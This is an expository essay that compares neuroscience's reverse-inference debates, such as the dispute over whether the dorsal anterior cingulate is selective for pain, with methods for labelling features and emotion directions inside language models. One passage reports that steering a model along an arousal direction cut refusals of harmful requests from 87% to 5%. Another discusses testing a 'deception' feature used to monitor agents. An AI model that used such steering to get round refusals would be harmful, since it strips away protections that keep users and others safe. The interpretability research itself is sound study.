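Many papers had linked the anterior cingulate to cognitive conflict. Researchers had also linked its upper part, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC), to pain, executive control (the ability to direct one's own thinking) and salience (standing out and drawing attention). Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used Neurosynth to decide between these accounts.

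They first ran forward inferences for 21 terms and found that each was associated with some activity in the dACC, the familiar problem of a region that seems to respond to everything. When they ran reverse inferences, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" were associated with activity across most of the region. They then tested eight evenly spaced points along its midline. "Pain" was significant at seven of them, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest z-score at six of the eight points. The top term was "chronic pain" at one of the other two points and "clinically" at the other, where "pain" came second.

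Lieberman and Eisenberger had argued for years that social rejection and physical pain have a common basis in the brain. Their 2015 paper cites a pooled analysis of 33 studies of rejection, in which the most reliable response fell at a point where Neurosynth's top term is "pain". This result supports their view if "pain" is the right label for that point, but if "distress" or "something important is happening" fits equally well, it may show only that rejection is upsetting or hard to ignore.

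They also thought that some of the confusion about the dACC came from anatomical errors. In studies that used the term "dACC", the most reliable activation lay just above it, in an area involved in movement. Yarkoni's 2011 paper introducing Neurosynth had put the dACC in the wrong place. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), Yarkoni admitted the mistake but pointed out that Lieberman and Eisenberger's influential 2003 study of social exclusion had made it too. At the location that study reported, Neurosynth's top terms concern movement, and "pain" is not significant.

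### Three rivals out of 3,000 terms

Yarkoni agreed that parts of the dACC are active more often in studies of pain than in most others, but he objected to the word "selective". The main analysis compared pain with only three other groups of terms, although Neurosynth has more than 3,000 terms and can easily rank them all. The analysis left out several processes that well-known accounts link to the region, including fear, learning what things are worth, and control of the heart and other organs. Yarkoni mapped terms for these processes and found that they were associated with the dACC too.

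Lieberman and Eisenberger had checked the full ranking, as the six points out of eight show, but they ranked the terms by z-score. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for an association and indicates little about the association's size. If two words are equally strongly associated with a region, but one appears in 400 studies and the other in 100, the first will have a z-score about twice as high. Yarkoni compared this to calling a drug the only effective treatment for depression because a drug trial with 3,000 people gave a smaller p-value than a psychotherapy trial with 100.

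This objection doesn't explain why pain beat executive control, since "executive" appears in more studies (531) than "pain" (410). It is stronger for "conflict" and "salience", which appear in fewer than 250 studies each, and for "fear", which appears in only about 2% of the database.

Ranking terms by posterior probability changes which ones come first. At one point in the dACC the top terms are "experiencing" (86%), "pain" (82%) and "empathic" (81%). At another they are "aversive", "anxiety disorders" and "conditioned", with "pain" further down the list. At a third, "happy faces" comes third with 82%. Lieberman and Eisenberger had avoided posterior probabilities because they are less reliable for rare terms, and the high rank of "happy faces" suggests their concern was reasonable. Yarkoni agreed that estimates for rare terms are erratic, but said the solution was to wait for more data,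 because a z-score is no substitute for an effect size.

He also compared pairs of terms, using only studies that mentioned one of the two. Pain activated the dACC significantly more often than emotion or touch did, but not significantly more often than salience, fear or control of the organs. Each test used only a few hundred studies and could easily have missed a real difference, but the database had not shown that pain activated the dACC more often than those last three did.

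Yarkoni described another bias, which a larger database would not fix. Experimenters can reliably produce strong pain with a device attached to the skin. To produce fear or disgust, they often show pictures, which few people find very upsetting. Even if the dACC played the same part in pain and fear, strong pain would activate it more often than weak fear. Yarkoni suspected that this had inflated the figures for pain, because pain seemed to score higher than almost every other term across large parts of the brain.

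### What the 12% means

In *Pain in the ACC?* (2016), Wager, Atlas and colleagues looked up the 647 studies that reported activation within 8 mm of one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain. They used titles and abstracts to sort the first 240 by topic, instead of counting words. Pain was the topic of 12%, about the same share as language, emotion, attention or memory. Half the studies were about some form of cognition. Someone who inferred pain from activation at this point would have been wrong about seven times in eight.

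Most of the gap between this result and Neurosynth's figures of around 80% comes from the prior. If pain studies are about as common as the word "pain", at 3.5%, then an activation that raises the probability to 12% has a Bayes factor of about 3.8. With a prior of 50%, the same factor would give 79%. If memory studies are about as common as the word "memory", at 16%, then a posterior of about 12% means the activation is slight evidence against memory. These comparisons are rough, since a paper can use a word without being about it, but they suggest that the activation favours pain over memory even though both end up equally probable.

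Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, argued for posterior probabilities with "fair priors". Fair priors make sense for working out which processes a region responds to most distinctively, but the frequencies in the literature make more sense for guessing what a study picked from that literature was about. Neither gives the right prior for a new experiment, because that prior depends on what the experiment's subjects are doing.

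Lieberman and Eisenberger also said that their critics had misread the word "selective". In replies that Yarkoni quotes, they distinguished a strong sense, in which only pain activates the dACC, from a weak sense, in which pain activates it more reliably than the other terms of interest do. They said they had meant the weak sense and would have been just as happy with "preferentially activated". They added that neuroscientists often use "selective" this way after comparing only a few categories, and that Yarkoni's 2011 paper had done so with three terms.

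They are right about the common usage. But the weak sense lets researchers decide which terms are of interest, and Yarkoni pointed out that someone could leave out pain and use the same method to write a paper called "The dACC is selective for fear". Lieberman and Eisenberger explained that they had left out fear because they saw it and pain as part of the same family of distress-related processes. Their paper also suggests, as its most speculative idea, that the dACC responds to threats to survival in general, including hunger, thirst and breathlessness. If either is right, the evidence supports a label like "distress" or "threat". The choice of label matters when a person might only be frightened, because the evidence doesn't justify inferring pain in those cases.

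To distinguish between such close alternatives, Mouraux and Iannetti (2018) argue in *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* that researchers should compare pain with painless sensations that are equally unpleasant, noticeable and important to the person. The sound of fingernails scraping down a blackboard, for example, is horrible but doesn't hurt. Researchers have done part of this by comparing painful stimuli with equally noticeable sounds and touches. They saw largely the same responses in a group of regions that includes the anterior cingulate, and a virtually identical response in people born unable to feel pain. The scan is therefore a poor sign of pain whenever something else could have caught the person's attention. Some neurons may still be specific to pain, because a scan averages over so many cells that it could miss them.

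### Machery's defence

The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a way to make reverse inference sound without choosing a prior. In a 2014 article called *In Defense of Reverse Inference*, he argued that researchers should use it only to compare hypotheses with one another. The question is then which of two named processes makes the activation more probable, and the answer is a ratio:

P(Z | X₁) / P(Z | X₂)

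In the invented example at the start of this section, the ratio is 4 for pain over memory and 1.1 for pain over fear. Neither figure depends on how common pain is, or on an average over many other processes. Such ratios suit many real experiments, in which researchers want to know which of two competing theories about what people do during a task the scan supports.

It also preserves part of Lieberman and Eisenberger's conclusion. An activation in the dACC may well be evidence for pain over executive control, even if pain remains improbable. The case for pain over salience is much weaker, given Yarkoni's direct comparison and the experiments with sounds and touches.

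But a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that pain is likely, since both hypotheses may be very improbable. The true explanation may also be missing from the list. Philosophers call this the problem of the "best of a bad lot", which Calzavarini and Cevolani discuss as a general weakness of reasoning to the best available explanation. Suppose researchers consider pain, memory and language, but their subjects are afraid. The data will strongly favor pain over the other two, because the region responds to fear almost as often as to pain. Scanning more people will make the choice among the three more certain, but it can't reveal that the list left out fear.

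### How a feature gets its label

The comparison set for a model's feature depends on how researchers found it. For a probe, it is the other class of labelled examples, such as the true statements in a set of truths and lies. For an emotion vector, it is the other emotions, whose average researchers subtract. Researchers don't explicitly choose a comparison set for a sparse autoencoder feature. They label the feature from the passages that activate it most strongly, so the comparison set is the rest of their text collection, plus any other explanations that occurred to the person reading those passages.

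That reader is now usually another language model, because there are far too many features for people to label. The largest sparse autoencoder in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) had about 34 million. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short description as its label. It then uses only that description to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other passages. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

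In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. Within one collection of text, these sentences often had an obvious theme, but in a different collection the same neuron seemed to have a different theme. The researchers called this an "interpretability illusion" and also found it for combinations of neurons. It happened partly because each collection covers only a small part of what people could write, so a reader who sees only encyclopedia articles can't discover what a neuron does with dialogue from novels.

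Automatic labels can go wrong in a similar way for the features of models newer and larger than BERT. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings using a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a public set of sparse autoencoders. They began with a feature whose automatic label was "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese, but did not respond to some specialised words such as "portafilter" and "ristretto". They also wrote sentences at four levels of relevance to coffee, from quantum physics to a man sipping a cappuccino, and the feature's activation rose with each level.

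Other labels did worse. A feature in a later layer labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", and so to the word "coffin". A feature labelled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts responded to other words containing "mor". Another, labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was just as active on text about a photographer adjusting the exposure for a sunset.

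Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand from one fairly small model, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. The researchers also say it can be hard to tell whether a description is wrong or the feature combines several concepts. The "exposure" feature may only need a better description, since "the word 'exposure'" fits everything they report. But anyone who used the original label to search conversations for dangerous chemicals would have wrongly flagged discussions of photography.

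### Testing a label

The simplest safeguard is to test a label on text the labeller hasn't seen. This catches descriptions that fit a few passages by chance, but it can miss the error of labelling a feature "coffee" when it also responds to "coffin". If "coffee" is thirty times as common as "coffin" in ordinary text, someone using that label will predict nearly all of the feature's activations correctly, even on new passages. Text from a different source helps more, which is the practical lesson of the work on BERT. Undertakers' websites would expose the mistake, but only if someone thought to test the label on them.

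A more demanding test uses near misses, which are texts that fit a rival explanation but not the label. They serve the same purpose as Mouraux and Iannetti's unpleasant but painless sounds. The first two rows below are based on cases that Ronge and colleagues found, and the others are invented.

| Label | Text to try | What an activation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Mourners lower a coffin | The letters "coff" |
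| Exposure to hazards | A photographer sets the exposure | The word "exposure" |
| Fear | "I fear we're out of milk" | The word "fear" |
| Fear | A calm notice about high-voltage cables | Danger |
| Deception | A magician explains a card trick | Trickery as a topic |
| Deception | Someone sincerely repeats a common myth | False statements |

Researchers also need texts that fit the label but lack the usual words. If a feature labeled "fear" stays inactive on a passage about a character whose hands shake as she hears footsteps on the stairs, the label is too broad. Near misses, such as texts about anger, should be as vivid as the texts about fear. Comparing terrifying stories about fear with mild sentences about anger would repeat the mistake of comparing strong pain with weak disgust.

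The third test covers the whole range of activation. Researchers divide a feature's activations into bands from weakest to strongest, sample passages from each band, and check how many fit the label. Here is an invented example for a feature labelled "fear":

| Activation | Passages | Share that involve fear |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 98% |
| Medium | 900 | 60% |
| Weak | 9,000 | 10% |

Someone who reads only the hundred passages with the strongest activations will think the label is nearly perfect, but over all 10,000 passages it is right about 15% of the time. Only a strong activation is a good sign of fear. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers raising this possibility about their own features: "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

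Neuroscientists can also scan new people, add a startling but painless condition, and report weak responses as well as strong ones. But every extra condition takes scanner time, so their comparison sets stay small. An outside researcher can run thousands of near misses through a language model without full access to it, as long as someone provides a tool that reports a feature's activation on any text. Ronge and colleagues used a public website called Neuronpedia for this. A customer who sees only the model's replies can't run any of these tests.

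With full access to a model, researchers can look for rival labels that nobody has thought of. They can record a feature's activation on every token of an enormous collection of text, set aside the passages that fit the label, and read the others where the feature is active. If the collection mentions coffins, those passages will turn up even if nobody guessed that spelling mattered. This partly answers the "best of a bad lot" problem. Brain imaging has no equivalent, because nobody can scan a person during every experience they might have.

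Researchers who can read the weights can also search for text that isn't in any collection. For a feature labeled "fear", they start with a passage unrelated to fear, calculate which word change would raise the feature's activation most, make the change, and repeat. If the activation becomes strong while the passage is still unrelated to fear, they have found a false alarm. These passages are often gibberish, so they may reveal little about how the feature behaves in ordinary use.

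The choice of text still matters, even for someone with full access. If a feature was labelled "deception" using web pages, those pages may have included thousands of stories about swindlers and hardly any records of an AI agent working through a long programming task. A company that wants to use the feature to monitor its agents should draw most of its near misses from such records, including honest mistakes, abandoned plans and discussions of other people's lies.

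## Whether psychological categories fit the system

Testing a feature on near misses can show that it responds to fear and not merely to the word "fear". But researchers who run such a test assume that fear is a single category, distinct from anger, and that the system also distinguishes the two. If that is wrong, they can still calculate P(X | Z), but the result will reflect how they sorted their experiments rather than what the brain or the model was doing.

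A psychological word may name more than one state in a model, much as "jade", a standard example in philosophy, names two minerals. Jewellers use the word for both jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ chemically, so averaging samples of jade would give a formula that fits neither. Suppose a model represents fear of injury and fear of embarrassment along two directions at right angles. A researcher who averages over equal numbers of both kinds of text gets a direction halfway between them, and each kind of fear has about 71% of its full strength along it. This "fear" vector would work quite well even though the model has no single state of fear.

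### A list of mental processes

Poldrack was objecting to this kind of lumping when he complained that BrainMap's categories were too coarse. He argued that reverse inference needs a cognitive ontology, a systematic list of mental processes that records which are kinds or parts of others and which tasks engage them. He and his colleagues later started one online, the Cognitive Atlas.

Finer categories help only if they match how functions are divided in the brain. In a 2010 paper, Poldrack imagined that fMRI had been invented in the 1860s, when psychologists divided the mind into faculties that few would recognise today. Researchers would have designed a task for each faculty, subtracted the activity measured during a control task and published the resulting maps. Brain activity differs somewhere between almost any two tasks, so the maps would have seemed to confirm that the faculties were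 real.

### Emotion words and the brain

Emotion is a good test case because psychologists have rival accounts of it. *Improving Language Models for Emotion Analysis* (2024) outlines the three main theories. Basic emotion theory holds that there are a few distinct emotions, usually including fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. Psychological constructionism holds that people build emotions out of more general ingredients, including valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how calm or agitated it is). Appraisal theory holds that emotions follow from how a person judges a situation, such as whether it is pleasant and who caused it.

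In 2012 Kristen Lindquist, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues pooled imaging studies to test the claim that each basic emotion has its own place in the brain. Researchers had linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula, anger to the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness to the anterior cingulate. Lindquist and colleagues found little evidence that any emotion activated its supposed region both consistently and specifically. The same regions were active across several emotions and in tasks unrelated to emotion.

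Barrett takes this as evidence that words like "fear" do not correspond to dedicated circuits. She thinks the brain assembles each instance of fear from general-purpose networks, and that two instances may have little in common. In *Reverse inference problem*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she criticises a criminal defence that linked aggression to brain regions that become more active for almost any mental event.

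In 2010 Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann pooled imaging studies of five basic emotions, much the same kind of data that Lindquist used. They reported that each emotion had consistent neural correlates, and that these differed between every pair of emotions. Their finding is compatible with Lindquist's, because the differences need only be selective in the weak sense from the dispute over the anterior cingulate.

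The most striking evidence that emotions have distinct patterns of brain activity came in 2015 from a team that included both Wager and Barrett. The team used whole-brain activity from 148 studies to predict which of five emotions each study was about, and was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Each emotion had a typical pattern spread over many brain systems. So the two sides largely agree that no region is dedicated to fear, but that a distributed pattern can help identify it.

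They disagree about what the pattern is. Barrett and two colleagues argued in 2017 that it is a statistical summary that need not occur in any single case of fear, just as no household contains the average 2.4 people. They are right about that, but a summary that can classify new studies must reflect something that studies of the same emotion have in common, and this may not be the emotion itself. Studies of disgust often show people dirty or rotten things, and studies of fear often show frightened faces, so the classifier might partly be detecting the brain's response to the type of picture.

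Brain imaging also supports appraisal theory. In a 2015 experiment by Amy Skerry and Rebecca Saxe, 22 people read short stories in a scanner and inferred what the characters felt. This is the brain experiment that most resembles giving stories to a language model. *A First Step in Combining Cognitive Event Features and Natural Language Representations* (2017), which reuses the data, reports that the 200 stories were rated on 38 appraisals and labelled with 20 emotions. Skerry and Saxe found that the appraisals explained which stories produced similar brain activity better than either basic emotions or valence and arousal did. The result applies to brain regions involved in thinking about other minds, and it concerns people's knowledge of emotion rather than their own feelings.

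### Emotion words in language models

If emotion words match divisions in a model's activations, a direction for anger found in one kind of text should work in another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, tested this on tweets, everyday dialogues, people's accounts of events in their lives, and machine-written scenarios. For each of six emotions, they took up to 200 pairs of passages, one expressing the emotion and one expressing another, and extracted a direction that separated them. They counted the direction as correct on a new pair if the passage expressing the emotion scored higher along it. The directions from different datasets were similar, and using one dataset's direction on another reduced accuracy only slightly. This is good evidence that a direction for anger captures more than the peculiarities of one dataset.

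How clearly the emotions separate depends on the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar also trained probes to pick out one of the six emotions from the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When they gave the model tweets without any instruction, no layer gave more than 57% accuracy. When they told it to identify the emotion, accuracy reached 81% in the later layers. With a longer prompt that had the same intent, accuracy peaked at 58%. They suggest that differences in prompts and datasets explain why earlier studies disagreed about which layers represent emotion.

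A model that is about to output "anger" or "fear" must contain something that distinguishes those words, so some of the neat divisions that studies find between emotions may come from the task of naming them. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, asked models to name the emotion in each passage and analysed only the passages where the answer matched the human label. This made sense for studying how models succeed at the task, but it selects the cases in which human emotion words fit best.

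Results for single neurons are less clear-cut. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, counted a neuron as selective for an emotion if, in over 90% of comparisons, it activated more strongly on a random passage with that emotion than on one without it. Across six basic emotions, an average of 75% of the neurons in each layer of a Llama model passed, including 98% for sadness but only 48% for fear. Reichman and colleagues compare this to the constructionist view of the brain, because overlapping, multipurpose parts carry the information. Passage length could also explain the sadness result. The researchers scored each neuron by its highest activation anywhere in the passage, which tends to be higher in longer passages. If the sad passages were longer than the rest, most neurons would appear to select for sadness.

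Maheswaran and Desarkar, using a different criterion, found only 100 to 200 emotion-specific neurons per layer. About 10 of these stayed the same across datasets, and changing the prompt could change which emotion a neuron was associated with. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, reported emotion directions that hold across contexts and identified neurons and attention heads that help produce them. For now, emotion words seem to fit directions better than individual neurons.

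Even a stable direction may reveal little about the emotion in a single passage. Reichman and colleagues derived their directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions, then compared them with directions from eight collections of human writing, ranging from English tweets to old German plays. The average similarity was high, between 0.83 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. Yet probes trained on the rewritten sentences correctly identified the emotion in human writing only 39–47% of the time.

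### Valence, arousal and appraisals

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for more general dimensions underlying the emotion words. They took Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, averaged a model's activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average for neutral comments to get a vector for each emotion. They also asked the model to rate the 27 words for valence and arousal. Then they found the main ways the vectors differed (their principal components) and calculated which combination of these best matched the ratings.

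In Llama, the component that varied most had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, and a combination of components reached 0.97. For arousal, no single component exceeded 0.54, but a combination reached 0.87. The combinations scored higher partly because the researchers chose the weights to match those 27 ratings. On a harder test, using human ratings of 44,728 English words, the correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, so the axes accounted for about 50% and 5% of the variation. Sun and colleagues reply that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack.

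The 27 emotions also formed a rough circle on the plane of valence and arousal, as they do in a well-known psychological model. Sun and colleagues measure roundness by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances. Llama scored 4.1, the smaller Qwen model 3.1 and the larger one 2.8. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would also score about 2.8, so the circle is convincing in Llama but not in the larger Qwen model.

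Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used comments from the same dataset and found that emotions formed a V instead of a circle, with neutral at the point and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the arms. They trained a classifier to tell each pair of emotions apart, used its accuracy as the distance between them, and mapped the emotions in two dimensions. In 36 of the 42 layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B, the map matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance.

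But the distances between emotions were far from two-dimensional. In Gemma they were spread over about 17 dimensions, out of a possible 19 for 20 emotions. Choi and Weber attribute most of this spread to noise and irrelevant variation, but it could also support describing the model with emotion words. The classifiers averaged over 90% accuracy, so most pairs of emotions were about equally far apart, as they would be if the emotions were separate categories.

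Valence has the best support of any dimension. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports valence correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 in two further open models. Reichman and colleagues did not fit their components to ratings, yet the strongest resembled valence, while one resembling arousal came fourth. They interpreted the second as control and the third as approach versus avoidance, based on the order of the emotions along each. With so few emotions, several psychological scales can fit the same order. They placed anger on the avoidance side, for instance, although many psychologists consider it an approach emotion.

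Tak and colleagues trained probes for emotions and appraisals in a small version of Llama and compared the resulting directions. They used 6,800 descriptions of emotional events, for which people had reported one of 13 emotions and rated 23 appraisals. In the early layers, the directions were related as psychologists would expect, with anger close to the appraisal that someone else was responsible. By the last layer, the emotion directions were nearly at right angles to the appraisal directions.

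Tak and colleagues also changed the appraisals inside the model. Before adding an appraisal direction, they removed whatever it shared with the other 22, to change one appraisal at a time. At layer 9 of 16, adding "someone else is responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and subtracting it made "guilt" more common. The same procedure gave psychologically implausible results in earlier layers and had no effect in later ones. They say it remains unclear whether appraisals cause the model's emotion label or are only correlated with it.

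These vocabularies can all be partly right, because they describe overlapping parts of the same activations. Pleasantness is one of the appraisals and also close to valence, and an emotion word can name a region in a space of appraisals. The choice between them still matters for reverse inference, because fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated. A strong reading on those two axes could support the claim that a passage involves an unpleasant, agitated state, but not that it involves fear.

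### Features without human words

Sparse autoencoders seem to avoid the problem because they learn their dictionary before anyone proposes a label. Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2, an early language model.

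Researchers compared two dictionaries by inserting features from the larger into the smaller. A feature added information if it made the smaller dictionary better at reconstructing the model's activations, and largely duplicated something already there if it made the reconstruction worse. The smaller dictionary was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger one, which was twice its size, had no close counterpart in it. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure".

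Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs to activate only a single feature. Training rewards using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

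Leask and colleagues showed that this happens in practice by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. The parts explained only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, but the result still shows that a feature with a clear label may not be a basic unit. One dictionary might have a single feature for fear, while another has separate features for fear of illness, ghosts and exams. A researcher who counted how often "fear" was active would get different results from the two dictionaries, even though the model was the same.

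Retraining a dictionary can also change the list of features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing if another dictionary had one with a similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in nearly every run, and about 10% in almost none.

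This instability is less damaging than it sounds, because the unstable features contributed little to reconstructing activations or predicting text. Their automatic descriptions also mentioned fragments of words far more often than those of stable features did. Few of the unstable features reappeared individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and south-east.

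Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial example. They put 20 known features in a single plane and found that each reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while features with more room reappeared almost every time. If emotions lie close to a plane of valence and arousal, dictionaries might divide them differently from run to run for the same reason. A feature that reappears in every run isn't necessarily a basic unit either, since the runs all use the same method and dictionary size. A sparse autoencoder doesn't start from human words, but its designers still influence the categories when they choose the dictionary size and how many features may be active at once. People or language models then describe the results in human words.

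### Whether human words can find only human categories

*The Anthropic Problem*, a blog essay, argues that researchers who search a model for human emotions are bound to find them. It criticizes *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which looked for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the model had states with no human name, this method would label each one as the nearest human emotion. The essay suggests that what the paper calls "desperation" is really avoidance that the model learned when training punished it for failing.

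The objection is correct that finding a direction proves little, since researchers could find one even for a made-up category that consists of anger about money and joy about food. But "learned avoidance" is also a human category, developed by psychologists who studied people and animals, so switching to that label still leaves open whether a human category fits the model. The label does suggest a test, because if punishment during later training produced the pattern, the pattern should be weak or missing in a copy of the model saved before that stage.

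Human categories are arguably a reasonable place to start with a language model, because it learned from human text. Writers distinguish anger from fear, so making the same distinction helps a model predict what an angry character will say next. This raises the prior probability that a model draws such distinctions, though it may also draw others that writers never named.

A psychological category can be justified by predicting cases that played no part in defining it. Researchers can find a direction using only anger about money and test it on joy about food, where it should fail. They can also find a direction using fear of injury and test it on fear of embarrassment. If the directions for these two fears are at right angles, each will be useless for detecting the other, and "fear", like "jade", will turn out to be one word for two different things. Maheswaran and Desarkar ran a mild version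 of this test by exchanging directions between datasets, and the emotion words passed.

Researchers have also made successful predictions using valence and arousal. Sun and colleagues fitted their axes to emotion ratings, then found that adding arousal reduced refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, while random directions had no systematic effect. Their explanation is that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", lie at different positions on the axes from words typical of compliance. So the axes may predict refusals because they affect the model's choice of words, even if the model isn't in anything like an agitated state.

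Testing how well categories predict a model's behaviour can rule out bad ones, but several good ones may survive. With full access to a model, researchers can record its activations once, describe them in emotion words, in valence and arousal, and in appraisals, and compare how well each vocabulary predicts the model's behaviour on new text. They would have to allow for the number of terms, since 23 appraisals can fit more patterns than two dimensions can. The best vocabulary will also depend on what they want to predict. Valence may be enough to predict whether a reply will sound cheerful, but predicting whether a model will blame the user requires a term for who is responsible.

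## Whether decoded information is used

Even with the right categories, researchers have to decide which activity to read them from. Most of the neuroscientists in the earlier examples inferred mental processes from one brain region at a time, and nearly every region they examined turned out to respond to several things. In 2011 Poldrack recommended a sounder kind of reverse inference, which neuroscientists call decoding. Researchers train a computer program to recognise mental processes from whole patterns of brain activity, then measure how often it is right about people and experiments it was not trained on.

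Decoding lets researchers measure how often they misidentify a mental process from brain activity, instead of guessing. But a decoder can recognise a process from activity that plays no part in carrying it out, and a probe trained on a language model's activations can do so too.

### From single regions to whole patterns

Suppose researchers want to tell from a scan whether someone is looking at a face or a house. They scan people looking at each and label the scans. If they use 1,000 voxels, each scan is a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear classifier scores a scan by computing a weighted sum of these numbers and adding a constant. A direction's activation in a language model is the same kind of weighted sum. A positive score means "face" and a negative one means "house". Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. With 1,000 weights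 and only a few hundred scans, a classifier can match its training labels perfectly by luck, so researchers judge it on scans kept out of training.

A classifier that works on new people in the same experiment may have learned something peculiar to that experiment, such as the brightness of the face photographs it used. Scans from other laboratories' experiments provide a harder and more informative test.

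Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, ran this harder test. The team, which included Poldrack, pooled 30 studies with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions. They gave each brain map several labels, since pressing a button on seeing a face involves vision, faces and a hand. Then they repeatedly trained a decoder on 27 studies and tested it on the other three. They measured the chance that a map involving a concept scores higher than a map without it, which is 50% for guessing. The decoder recognised nearly all the concepts in the unseen studies, and did better than Neurosynth. It did poorly on looking at digits, and it did better on new people than on new studies, so the particular task still mattered. Most of the concepts were fairly basic, such as faces, words and moving the left foot.

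In *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022) built a decoder from tens of thousands of brain maps that researchers had uploaded to a public website. It ranked about 100 concepts by how well they fitted a map from a new study, and 66% of the correct concepts came in the top ten, compared with about 10% for a random ranking. The decoder was much weaker on working memory and on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think.

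Menuet and colleagues examined how the decoder reached its answers and found that it identified face recognition mostly from activity related to the right hand, which people in those experiments commonly used to respond. It also confused perceiving emotions with perceiving faces, because most of the emotion experiments on the website showed people faces. Testing on new studies hadn't revealed either shortcut, because those studies were designed in the same ways.

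### Right for the wrong reason

In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Weiskopf distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. Someone making a predictive inference needs only a reliable sign of a mental process, much as a doctor can use a blood test for diabetes without measuring its cause. Someone making a functional inference also claims that the activity carries out the process. Brain activity that controls the right hand can predict face recognition, but nobody thinks that people use it to recognise faces. Weiskopf argues that high accuracy supports the predictive claim but is often mistaken for support for the functional one. Hebart and Baker (2017) trace part of this confusion to the history of decoding, which grew out of both practical prediction and the study of brain function.

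One of Weiskopf's examples is a study of intentions. People in a scanner chose freely whether to add or subtract numbers, and a classifier predicted their choice from activity four seconds before they were aware of having made it. It was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that two brain regions encoded the intention before the person had consciously decided. But if people tend to alternate between adding and subtracting, activity left over from the previous choice could predict the next one without being an intention.

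The weights can mislead too. Suppose the signal in region A rises by 1 when a person lies, but drift in the scanner adds a random amount to it. Region B picks up the same drift and nothing else. Subtracting B from A removes the drift and leaves only the signal from lying, so the best classifier gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −1. Anyone who assumed that regions with large weights are involved in lying would include B, even though B's activity alone contains no information about lying. Weiskopf cites a similar example in which the uninformative region gets twice the weight of the informative one.

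Neuroscientists trusted linear classifiers because a neuron responds, very roughly, to a weighted sum of its inputs, and a linear classifier also computes a weighted sum. If a classifier can extract some information from a brain region, other neurons could presumably extract it too. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, reply that this doesn't show that any neurons do. They also point out that researchers rarely know which information a classifier relies on, even in the best-understood parts of the brain.

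Their clearest evidence comes from motion perception. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion correctly 86% of the time using activity in the primary visual cortex and only 65% using activity in V5/MT+. The likely reason is a broad bias in how early visual areas respond to different directions, which shows up in voxels but has little to do with how the neurons encode motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. In monkeys, fMRI classifiers could not tell faces apart using activity in certain regions where single-neuron recordings showed strong responses to a face's identity.

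Information can be present before the brain has used it. The signals leaving the eye contain all the information the visual system receives, so a powerful enough program could use them to tell whether someone is looking at a friend, even though the eye itself doesn't recognise friends.

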